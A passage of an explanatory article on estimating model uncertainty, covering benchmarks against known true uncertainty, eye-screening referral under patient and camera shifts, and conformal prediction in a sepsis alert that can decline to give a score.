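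A correlation of 0.69 is useful for ordering cases but leaves many errors. If the estimates and the true values follow a joint bell curve after suitable rescaling, the estimates put two randomly chosen cases in the right order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a clinic has 1,000 cases and enough staff to review 100, reviewing those with the highest estimates would cover about 47 of the 100 that are truly the most uncertain. With a correlation of 0.16, the review would cover about 16, and a random selection would cover about 10.

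Rank correlation is also unaffected by scale. A method that reported a tenth of the true uncertainty for every patient would score a perfect 1, but an escalation threshold set in the units of the true uncertainty would then miss most of the patients who should be escalated. The benchmark therefore supports using these estimates to rank cases more than it supports comparing them with a fixed threshold.

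Every method's epistemic estimate matched the true spread better than it matched the spread and deployment gap together. Most methods measure only variation among their own predictions, which leaves out the gap. DEUP instead trains a second network to predict the first network's squared errors on held-out data. In principle this should reveal the gap, but squared errors also contain noise. Without repeated measurements of the same input, the researchers could subtract only a single average noise level. As a result, DEUP's epistemic estimate also rose and fell with the noise in the three patterns where the noise varied.

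Some methods' epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranked cases almost identically. In an evidential method built on decision trees, the two had a rank correlation of 1.00. That method divides its aleatoric estimate by a measure of evidence to get its epistemic one, and the evidence varied so little that a user who sorted patients by either estimate would get the same list. Some correlation is correct, however, because a model learns less from noisy data. The correlation between the true spread and the true noise was 0.42, and between a deep ensemble's two estimates it was 0.36.

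The number of predictions used to calculate a variance also affects a method's estimates. With a ten-member ensemble, the variance is noisy, and Wizgall and colleagues put its highest possible correlation with the true uncertainty at about 0.7. The limit would be lower with five members, a common choice. Monte Carlo dropout used 128 passes in the benchmark, which raised its limit to about 0.97.

Another factor was spectral normalization, a constraint on a network's layers that helps keep very different inputs from looking alike inside the network. SNGP uses it and scored 0.65, while deep kernel learning, a related method without it, scored 0.38. Adding the constraint to four other single-network methods raised each score by about 0.1, but it did not improve deep ensembles or dropout. Users therefore can't predict the quality of a method's estimates from its name alone.

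The ranking was fairly stable. An ordinary Gaussian process, VLGP and SNGP took the top three places under every kind of prior, although the tree-based methods rose by about four places when the true function also came from trees. The outcomes were still artificial, with normally distributed noise, and the neural-network prior used only small networks, which tend to produce smooth functions. All the tasks were regression problems, so the results don't show which method a hospital should choose for a yes/no diagnosis.

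### The wine test

Researchers who don't know the true uncertainty often test whether an epistemic estimate rises on out-of-distribution inputs. To check this practice, Wizgall and colleagues trained each method on white wines, each described by eleven chemical measurements, then estimated epistemic uncertainty for 1,500 other white wines and 1,500 red ones. The score is the share of red–white pairs in which the red wine has the higher estimate, so random guessing scores 0.5.

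Several methods scored 0.98. But red wines are chemically far from white ones, and measuring each wine's distance from the centre of the training data, which requires no predictive model, also scored 0.98. The researchers then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, about 134 of each.

| Score used to pick out red wine | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
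| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| VLGP | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| SNGP | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Bagged networks | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Evidential network | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Each bagged network trained on a different subsample of the data. No method scored above 0.67 on the matched wines, although the classifier scored 0.95, so the two colours still differed chemically. The matched red wines had much less sulfur dioxide than typical white wine and were more acidic in some respects.

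Readers should not expect an epistemic estimate to reach 0.95, though. In the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, where the researchers could calculate the true spread exactly, the spread was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones. Even this true value scored only 0.64 at telling them apart, because the spread was also high for many white wines. The deep ensemble scored almost exactly the same on those tasks, so its result, though much lower than the classifier's, is about what a perfect estimate of spread would achieve.

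The best methods in the main benchmark did worse here. The typical VLGP estimate was only 5% higher for the matched red wines than for the white ones, and the typical SNGP estimate was 15% lower. But after allowing for distance, their estimates correlated much more strongly with the true spread (0.90 and 0.76) than the ensemble's did (0.37). The ranking of methods on the wine test agreed closely with their ranking against true uncertainty before matching, but only weakly or not at all afterwards, depending on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

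A vendor who cites a detection score of 0.98 may therefore have shown only that the unfamiliar cases were far from the training data. A buyer should ask how well a simple measure of distance from the training data scores on the same test, and how well the system detects cases whose individual values are ordinary but whose combination is unusual. Even good answers would not show that the estimate identifies likely errors among patients similar to those in the training data, who may make up most of the caseload.

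There is also a mathematical reason to keep the two tasks apart. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal detector ranks each input by how common it is among unfamiliar cases relative to familiar ones. This ratio doesn't depend on what the model predicts. If one model predicted a wine's quality and another its price, they could err on quite different wines, but the ideal detector of red wine would be the same for both.

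The wine test covers one change of data and a small matched sample, and Wizgall and colleagues present it as an illustration. Still, it shows that success on one kind of unfamiliar input does not guarantee success on another.

### Data that never bear on the question

Benchmarks like this measure how well methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, but a user also needs to know what would reduce that uncertainty. In Young's example with two kinds of input, more training data would not reduce it.

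The inputs fall into two regions. All the training data comes from region A, where each label is a separate coin flip. In region B, one hidden coin toss fixes every label. The uncertainty about region B stays at 1 bit until a label from there is observed. All of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the result of the toss would know every label in the region.

Two standard statements about epistemic uncertainty conflict in this example. The first is that mutual information measures it, and mutual information is 1 bit here at every sample size. The second is that it is the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data, and that part is zero here. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both. He concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to the data someone can collect, and he divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can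 reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

Young also analyses a milder version of this extreme example, in which a few training points come from region B. More data then help, but slowly. In this version, labels in region B match the hidden toss 90% of the time, so the initial epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. If one training point in 10,000 comes from region B, at least a quarter of that uncertainty remains on average after 7,800 points. Ten labels taken directly from region B would leave less than 0.01 bits.

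Medical records can have a similar gap. A hospital that biopsies only the patients its model rates as high-risk won't learn the outcomes of those it sends home unless it follows up a sample of them.

More data of the same kind can increase epistemic uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, two candidate explanations make the same predictions within the range of the training data and different ones outside it. As the training set grew from 2 points to 32, the true mutual information at a point outside the range rose by about a quarter. The added data made the two explanations' predictions easier to tell apart but did not show which was right. Developers who validate a method by checking that its epistemic estimate shrinks as the dataset grows would mistake this correct behaviour for a fault.

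### What ensemble disagreement follows

Young's two theorems about ensembles describe opposite kinds of training, and in both the training procedure determines the disagreement.

The first covers systems trained across many simulated datasets to make predictions from a few examples. It assumes that the network can represent the best possible forecast, that this forecast is unique, and that training reaches it from any random start. When region B has 90% reliable labels, the best forecast for someone who doesn't know the hidden toss is 50%. Every network learns to predict 50%, so the disagreement between them disappears. In an ensemble that represented the ignorance, half the members would predict 90% and half 10%. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, the disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53. Standard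 calibration checks would not reveal the problem, because 50% is the correct average.

The second theorem covers linear models with more adjustable weights than data points, trained on noiseless data until they fit it exactly. The ensemble's variance is then

ensemble variance = (starting scale ÷ prior scale)² × true epistemic variance,

where the starting scale is the size of the random initial weights and the prior scale is the size of the weights that were plausible before seeing the data. The estimate is correct only if the developer happens to choose a starting scale equal to the prior scale. However, the same factor applies to every input, so in this setting the ensemble still puts cases in the correct order. An escalation threshold would be wrong, but a list of the most uncertain cases would be right.

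Most deployed ensembles satisfy neither set of conditions. Young argues that they fall between the two, but his proofs don't cover an ordinary nonlinear network trained for a limited time on one noisy dataset, and his experiments used very small models. The wine test is evidence in the ensembles' favour, because the deep ensemble's typical estimate was 1.49 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones, close to the true ratio of 1.36. So disagreement can follow the true uncertainty in practice, but given Young's results, users can't assume it will.

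### Rival definitions still in use

Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for different quantities, which is part of the difficulty. In the hospital-stay example, where the model predicts 7 days, four common definitions give four different values.

| What counts as epistemic uncertainty | Value (days²) |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the ensemble's members, who all predict 7 | 0 |
| Spread of the functions that the data leave plausible | 0.5 |
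| Excess error relative to the one true function, if the true expected stay is 6 | 1 |
| Expected excess error over all the plausible functions | 4.5 |

The third definition is the regret that Paplhám and colleagues use. Wizgall and colleagues object that it can be zero when a model with little data is right by luck. They choose the fourth definition, which depends on a prior that nobody knows for real data. Paplhám and colleagues ask researchers to state which decision an estimate is meant to support.

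Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando list further definitions of epistemic uncertainty, including the number of plausible models and how sparse the training data are near an input. They also prove that an ensemble's size limits how much its members can disagree. With five networks, mutual information cannot exceed about 2.3 bits, however unfamiliar the input, so moderately and extremely unfamiliar inputs may receive similar values.

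Many sources still define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, but they differ on what counts as reducing it. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) includes better data, refined models and expert judgement, and Haußmann and colleagues add better theory. On this broad reading, the uncertainty in Young's example is reducible after all. Young accepts that many practitioners would defend the definition this way, but replies that their software is often built on the narrow reading, for instance when it handles high epistemic uncertainty by adding more of the same data.

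*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third kind of uncertainty, which it calls ontological, about whether the analysis uses the right variables and categories. A model of hospital stays could have this problem if it leaves out whether a patient has anyone at home to help, and more records with the same columns would not fix it.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep dividing uncertainty into two kinds. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Kirchhof and colleagues question whether the division is meaningful, Bickford Smith and colleagues consider it too limited, and Sale and colleagues defend it and blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues propose deriving the measures from the choice of model and loss function instead of arguing over definitions. Their formula includes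 a term for the mismatch between the model and reality. The other terms can come from the model's predictions alone, but this one generally requires knowing the truth, which Wizgall and colleagues knew only because they generated the outcomes themselves.

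## Eye screening: referring uncertain cases when the patients change

A clinic can't know the true uncertainty of a prediction, but it can count its model's mistakes. If it sends the cases the model is least certain about to a specialist, it can check how many errors remain among the rest, and whether that number changes with different patients or cameras. Researchers have tested this in detail for eye screening, after earlier work on artificially damaged data.

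### Calibration on damaged data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared up to seven methods of estimating uncertainty on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photo collections, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements. They damaged the photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. In the advertising data, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones. As the damage to the photos increased, accuracy fell and calibration error rose.

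One of the methods was temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident networks. The developer divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit held-out data. This worked well on clean and lightly damaged photos, but the calibration error rose steeply as the damage increased. The table shows the expected calibration error across all the damaged versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

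| Method | CIFAR-10: median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: median | Upper quartile | Advertising: median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

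Deep ensembles held up best on the photos. They had ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help. On the advertising data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse.

Results on clean data were also a poor guide to results on damaged data. Variational inference was the least accurate method on clean digits, but it gave by far the best probabilities when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted.

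Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, objected that success on artificially damaged data does not guarantee success on real patients. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, leaving out groups such as patients with epilepsy or planned admissions, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about the missing groups. Nearly all the methods for estimating uncertainty failed this test, except on newborns, who differed most from the other patients. When the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, most of the networks became more confident.

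Calibration under shift has since improved for models built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent models stayed well calibrated on shifted images, while the calibration of older models deteriorated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found a similar advantage for adapted foundation models, though adjusting their probabilities after training still helped.

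Results for satellite images are more mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how ensembles and temperature scaling changed the calibration error of foundation models for such images. Among six of these models, at the strongest level of corruption, ensembles reduced the error for five and temperature scaling increased it for four. Ovadia and colleagues' warning about calibration tuned on clean data therefore still applies to some current models.

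### The referral curve

Better calibration does not necessarily improve referral. For a yes/no question, temperature scaling moves every probability towards or away from 50% but does not change how the cases rank by uncertainty. A clinic that refers the fifth of its patients with the most uncertain predictions would therefore refer the same patients before and after scaling.

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested referral directly in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness, and clinics screen for it with photographs of the retina. Experts grade each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced), and patients at grade 2 or above should see an eye specialist. The networks had to predict whether a photograph was grade 2 or above. They trained on 35,126 photographs from the United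 States, about a fifth of which were in that range.

The researchers compared twelve methods. They scored each photograph by its total uncertainty, measured by entropy. To draw a referral curve, they sorted the test photographs by this score, set aside the most uncertain ones for a specialist and calculated the accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every referral rate from 0 to 100%. The curve rises if the scores are useful and stays flat if they are random. The same kind of curve can be drawn for a system that abstains on uncertain cases.

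A clinic can use the curve to find the referral rate that gives a target accuracy. If its specialists can see only 20% of patients, it can find the accuracy to expect on the other 80%. Both uses depend on future patients resembling those in the test.

### From American to Indian photographs

For the first shift, Band and colleagues tested the same networks on 2,929 photographs from India, which were noisier and came from a different patient population and different cameras. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the cases the system kept, for five of the methods. Each ensemble had three members.

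| Method | US: none referred | US: 50% referred | US: 70% referred | India: none referred | India: 50% referred | India: 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
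| Ensemble with variational inference | 87.8 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

A clinic comparing methods on the American photographs would have chosen the ensemble of dropout networks, because it was the most accurate at every referral rate shown. If the clinic referred half of 1,000 patients, it would expect about 11 errors among the 500 it kept. With Indian patients it would get about 60, compared with about 62 if it chose the 500 at random. The specialists would have 500 extra patients, but the error rate among the patients the clinic kept would barely fall.

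The variational ensemble looked like one of the weaker choices on the American photographs, but in India it would have left only about 32 errors, compared with about 38 for the deep ensemble. Increasing the deep ensemble's referrals from 500 patients to 700 would have caught only about eight more errors. Most of those 200 extra patients were cases it had already got right, with an error rate of about 4%, compared with 7.6% among the 500 patients it had originally kept.

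The AUC, the usual measure of diagnostic performance, did not reveal a problem when the patients changed. It is the chance that a diseased photograph gets a higher risk score than a healthy one. Before any cases were referred, all twelve methods had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Britain's National Health Service sets a minimum standard for automated screening: it should detect 85% of diseased cases (sensitivity) and clear 80% of healthy ones (specificity). Only the dropout methods met this standard on the American photographs, but essentially all the methods met it on the Indian ones.

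Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods the uncertainty scores in India were no better than random referral. They base this mainly on the AUC among the remaining patients, which fell as referrals increased. However, every method was more accurate after referring half the patients than before. For example, the deep ensemble's AUC fell from 94.2% to 91.2% while its accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. AUC can fall while accuracy rises because referral changes which patients remain to be ranked. The conclusion that the scores were no better than random fits the dropout ensemble well, but not the deep ensemble.

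A different mix of disease grades did not explain the result. When the researchers resampled the Indian photographs to match the American mix, referral still worked much worse than on the American photographs. They suspect that differences in cameras or demographics are responsible.

### One threshold, two clinics

The referral curves describe a clinic that always refers a chosen share of its patients. But a system that handles patients one at a time needs a fixed threshold, so the number of referrals depends on the patients' uncertainty scores. Most methods were typically less uncertain about the Indian photographs. An Indian photograph had a higher uncertainty score than an American one only 38% of the time with Monte Carlo dropout and 42% with the deep ensemble. A system using a threshold set in the United States would therefore probably have referred too few patients in India.

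Suppose clinic A sets a threshold of 0.4 bits using 1,000 of its own patients, and clinic B adopts it. Clinic B has somewhat more errors and lower scores.

| Uncertainty score (bits) | Clinic A: patients | Clinic A: errors | Clinic B: patients | Clinic B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 500 | 5 | 700 | 42 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 9 | 180 | 24 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 17 | 80 | 20 |
| Above 0.6 | 150 | 45 | 40 | 14 |
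| **Referred at 0.4 or above** | **300** | **62** | **120** | **34** |
| **Not referred** | **700** | **14** | **880** | **66** |

Clinic A refers 300 patients, and 14 errors remain among the cases it keeps (2%). With the same threshold, clinic B refers only 120 patients, and 66 errors remain among the cases it keeps (7.5%). The scores still rank cases usefully at clinic B, where the error rate rises from 6% in the lowest score band to 35% in the highest.

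Clinic B could cut its missed errors from 66 to 42 by lowering its threshold to 0.2 bits and referring 300 patients, as clinic A does. The remaining difference from clinic A's 14 comes from clinic B's higher error rate and weaker ranking, which a new threshold wouldn't change. No threshold would bring the error rate among unreferred patients below 6% unless the scores also separate right from wrong answers within the lowest band.

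Thresholds for the diagnosis itself can fail in the same way. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested chest X-ray models with thresholds tuned on data from the US National Institutes of Health. On another hospital's X-rays, one model's sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Its AUC for edema was still above 82%, so it ranked patients well, but it scored nearly all those with edema below the threshold. Another model's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue, however, rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

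*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) also found that thresholds did not transfer to a second dataset. The study chose a threshold for each of 12 organs to limit how much of the organ a model missed on CT scans. The thresholds met the limits on the original dataset. On the second, the average miss rate exceeded the limit for six organs when the limit was 5% and for seven when it was 10%.

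### Disease more severe than in training

For their second shift, Band and colleagues kept the American photographs but removed grades 3 and 4 from training. The networks were trained on no disease worse than moderate, then tested on 3,524 severe or advanced cases. Since all of these patients needed a specialist, accuracy is the percentage of cases the system detected.

| Method | Grades 0–2: none referred | Grades 0–2: 50% referred | Grades 3–4: none referred | Grades 3–4: 50% referred | Grades 3–4: 70% referred |
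|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.9 | 95.2 | 74.4 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.5 | 97.2 | 86.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 89.3 | 96.3 | 74.5 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| Radial variational inference | 86.7 | 93.5 | 52.0 | 59.3 | 63.9 |

Dropout did best here, although it had been among the worst methods for referral in India. The deep ensemble was no better than a single network.

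The method that would have misled a clinic this time is radial variational inference, which draws its random weights differently from the standard version. On the familiar grades, its accuracy was less than three percentage points below the deep ensemble's. But only about 15% of those photographs showed disease that needed referral, so a system that labelled every patient healthy would have been about 85% accurate. The radial method missed 48% of the severe cases. After it referred the most uncertain half, it still missed 41% of the rest. These are averages over six training runs whose results varied widely.

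The referral figures for severe cases are also somewhat optimistic. Band and colleagues referred the most uncertain half of the severe cases, but a clinic doesn't know in advance which cases are severe, so it has to apply one threshold to everyone. With dropout, a severe case got a higher uncertainty score than a milder one only 35% of the time, so a threshold that referred half of all patients would probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones.

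### Newer eye studies

Studies from 2026 have not found a method that works everywhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) adapted RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images. One version used SNGP, which had been among the best methods in Wizgall and colleagues' comparison with known true uncertainty. After training on the Indian photographs, the SNGP version transferred poorly to another retinopathy dataset, and its uncertainty scores did not reliably identify the diseased patients it had missed. Referring uncertain cases with a Bayesian version remained useful on the same dataset.

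A second paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 benchmark of retinal disease screening, evaluated test-time augmentation, which runs the network on several altered copies of an image and measures how much the answers vary. The method improved referral in some tests for glaucoma and for macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. For diabetic retinopathy, it could do worse than using the network's own confidence, which takes far less computation.

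In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, Xu, Wang and Fan (2026) trained glaucoma models on one collection of eye photographs and tested whether uncertainty was higher on another. Ordinary entropy scored 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, much like the dropout result for India. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.64, and their method, which compares two reconstructions of the image from different layers of the network, scored 0.87. The test did not measure whether any of these methods identifies wrong diagnoses.

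### Why a signal better than chance helped so little

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied systems that trace blood vessels in retinal photographs. The network decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a vessel, and a human reviews the uncertain pixels. The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score,

Dice = 2 × correctly marked vessel pixels / (all marked pixels + all true vessel pixels),

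which is 1 for a perfect tracing and 0 when there is no overlap. Maganti added noise and blur to the photographs, and for the strong shift also cut their resolution to a quarter. The error-finding score is the chance that a wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

| Shift | Dice score | Error-finding score | Reduction in error rate after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
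| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under the strong shift, the tracing was almost useless. The uncertainty still ranked errors better than chance, but this helped little, partly because there were more errors to catch. In Maganti's main tests, this deferral rule sent a quarter of the pixels to a human. If it did so here too, the figures imply that it caught 59% of the errors on clean photographs and 44% under the strong shift, compared with 25% for random deferral. On clean photographs, about 66 pixels in 1,000 were wrong, and about 27 would remain wrong after review. If damage raised the errors to 200 in 1,000, catching 44% would leave about 112, more than the 66 in a clean tracing that nobody had reviewed.

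The error-finding score also doesn't show where the errors fall in the uncertainty ranking. It compares all wrong pixels with all correct ones, but a reviewer sees only the most uncertain quarter. Deferral reduced the error rate by 7.9% under the mild shift and 25.0% under the strong one, though their scores were nearly the same. Under the mild shift, the reviewer would have caught only about 31% of the errors.

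Maganti offers another explanation, that most pixels were wrong under the strong shift, but a low Dice score does not establish this. Vessels typically fill only 10% to 15% of a photograph, so a network that missed nearly all of them could score 0.186 with only about one pixel in ten wrong.

Results on real photographs from two other collections were better. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.727, but the error-finding score barely changed, going from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. Maganti concludes that uncertainty is most reliable on unfamiliar data, where clinics need it most, but the results on artificial shifts contradict this. The main test set also had only 20 photographs, and the clean error-finding score for Monte Carlo dropout ranged from 0.722 to 0.838 across experiments.

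### What a clinic can check locally

Before using a system, a clinic can test it at the vendor's threshold on its own photographs that specialists have already graded. It should count the referrals, the errors among the unreferred cases and, separately, the severe cases that the system missed. It can then compare these errors with the number that would remain if it referred the same number of cases at random. The RETFound study adds another comparison, of false alarms and specialist workload. The clinic needs this comparison because a system can also avoid missing disease by calling more patients diseased, so zero missed cases does not prove that the uncertainty scores helped.

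Local photographs can also help the developer choose better settings. Band and colleagues repeated their experiment using 733 Indian photographs to choose training settings, but not for training itself. Average accuracy over the Indian referral curve rose for eight of the twelve methods. It rose from 89.0% to 91.1% for the ensemble of dropout networks but fell from 91.0% to 90.7% for the deep ensemble. A different smoothing setting in the image processing raised the deep ensemble's AUC in India from 67% to 82% at a 70% referral rate. A clinic should therefore repeat its checks after a change of camera or image software.

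Once the system is in use, the referral rate is the easiest thing to monitor because measuring it requires no diagnoses. In the two-clinic example, clinic B would refer about 12 of its first 100 patients instead of the expected 30. A stable referral rate is less informative than a changed one, because errors can increase without any change in the scores.

Counting errors is harder because the clinic must also follow up some of the patients the system clears. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined intensive-care records in which some outcomes are known only if a clinician ordered the test. Methods that corrected for only the change of hospital or only the missing outcomes could misstate a model's performance. If a specialist graded a random sample of 50 unreferred patients, clinic A would expect one error and clinic B about four. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below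 2%, a clinic would need about 150 sampled cases with no errors.

The same sample can test calibration, but a small group makes for a weak test. If 30 patients each have a stated risk of 10%, it would not be surprising to find anywhere from zero to six with the disease, and six is also the average result if the true risk is 20%. Clinics should check each disease separately where they can. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found that moving chest X-ray models from one dataset to another changed their calibration differently depending on the disease. One network's calibration error for fluid around the lungs rose from 0.100 to 0.181.

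For vessel tracing, Maganti suggests measuring the error-finding score on a small labelled sample and, if it falls below about 0.70, flagging whole images for review instead of individual pixels. But the score varied between 0.71 and 0.83 even when Maganti trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, so a small sample could easily give a false alarm or miss a real decline. A good score also doesn't rule out confident mistakes, such as thin vessels that the network labels as background with low uncertainty. To find these, a clinic would also have to check cases that the system had marked as certain.

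## A sepsis alert that can decline to predict

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert from the University of California San Diego, withholds its risk score and marks a patient as indeterminate when the patient's data look too unlike its training data. The eye-screening networks gave an answer for every photograph, and the clinic decided which answers to pass to a specialist. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the alerts. Two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022, and fewer patients with sepsis died over the next five months than a statistical model had forecast, though that result does not show whether withholding scores helped.

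### The case for "I don't know"

*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) argues that medical models should be able to abstain. When a model abstains, staff have a reason to seek expert help or collect more data, much as doctors ask a colleague about an unusual case. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. In one example, Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 models on resampled heart-disease records, compared the models' risk estimates for two patients, and said they would flag the patient with the wider spread of estimates as needing more information.

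They also describe assigning a penalty to abstention. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for an abstention. A model with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected penalty of 0.2 if it answers, so it should abstain if *c* is below 0.2. This simple version gives every mistake the same penalty, but missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than raising a false alarm. It also needs an accurate estimate of the chance of error, which a confidently wrong model can't provide.

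### Conformal prediction with nine patients

Conformal prediction, one of the methods that Kompa and colleagues recommend, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It needs a calibration set, which is a group of cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. For each case, the developer calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly the model's output fits the true outcome. A common choice is

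score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.

Suppose nine calibration patients have these scores, in ascending order:

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70.

The last patient might have had sepsis when the model put the risk at only 30%. With *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 90% coverage, the rank is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.70. For 80% coverage, it is the eighth score, 0.45. A new patient's set contains every answer with a score at or below the threshold.

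| Model's probability of sepsis | Score for "sepsis" | Score for "no sepsis" | Set at 90% | Set at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | No sepsis | No sepsis |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both answers | Empty |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.85 | Sepsis | Sepsis |

A hospital can treat a set with both answers, or with none, as an abstention.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the nine calibration patients, the score for the new patient's true outcome is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of not being the highest, which gives the coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's high calibration scores will produce larger prediction sets. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 calibration patients, because with nine the required rank rounds up to ten and there is no tenth calibration score.

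The argument requires exchangeability, which means the new patient could equally well have been any of the calibration patients. A distribution shift, such as a move to a different hospital or a new laboratory machine, can break this assumption.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over cases. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that coverage can be lower for some kinds of input and higher for others. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of 900 typical patients and 45% of 100 unusual ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%. No method can guarantee coverage for each patient without further assumptions.

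The average error rate also counts prediction sets that can't be wrong because they contain every possible outcome. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that forecasts which intensive-care patients with sepsis will die. At 90% confidence, the system was wrong for 438 of 4,187 test patients, or 10.5%, close to the intended rate. But it referred 1,229 of those patients to a clinician because it could not choose between survival and death. All the errors were therefore among the other 2,958 patients, for whom the error rate was about 15%. In data from other hospitals, it was about 19%. A doctor who saw a single answer labelled "90% confidence" would probably expect an error rate of 10%.

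The size of a prediction set also doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. A patient's set may contain both answers because half of all such patients develop sepsis or because the model has learned too little about them. Javanmardi and colleagues note that the classifiers used in most conformal systems represent only aleatoric uncertainty.

Recent work tries to recover the epistemic part by retraining. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, add the new case to the data with a candidate answer attached and measure how far the prediction moves towards that answer. For an exact Bayesian model, they prove that

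variance of the plausible models' probabilities = average probability × increase after adding the answer.

Suppose two equally plausible models put a patient's risk of sepsis at 90% and 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. Adding the patient to the data as a sepsis case makes the first model nine times as plausible as the second, which raises the average to 82%. Multiplying this increase of 0.32 by the original average of 0.5 gives 0.16, the same as the variance. If both models had put the risk at 50%, adding the case would not have changed the average, and the variance would have been zero. As with a deep ensemble, this measure doesn't detect an error that all the plausible models share.

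### How COMPOSER withholds a score

COMPOSER uses conformal prediction for a different purpose. Instead of finding which answers fit a patient, it tests whether the patient fits the training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe the procedure, which runs every hour:

1. The software reads 40 variables from the patient's record, including heart rate, laboratory results and age. It shrinks older measurements towards the average for all patients. At the setting where training starts, a day-old result keeps 54% of its weight.
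2. A neural network condenses the record into a short list of numbers.
3. The software compares this list with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It measures likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and lower as they diverge.
4. For each set, it calculates a p-value, the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
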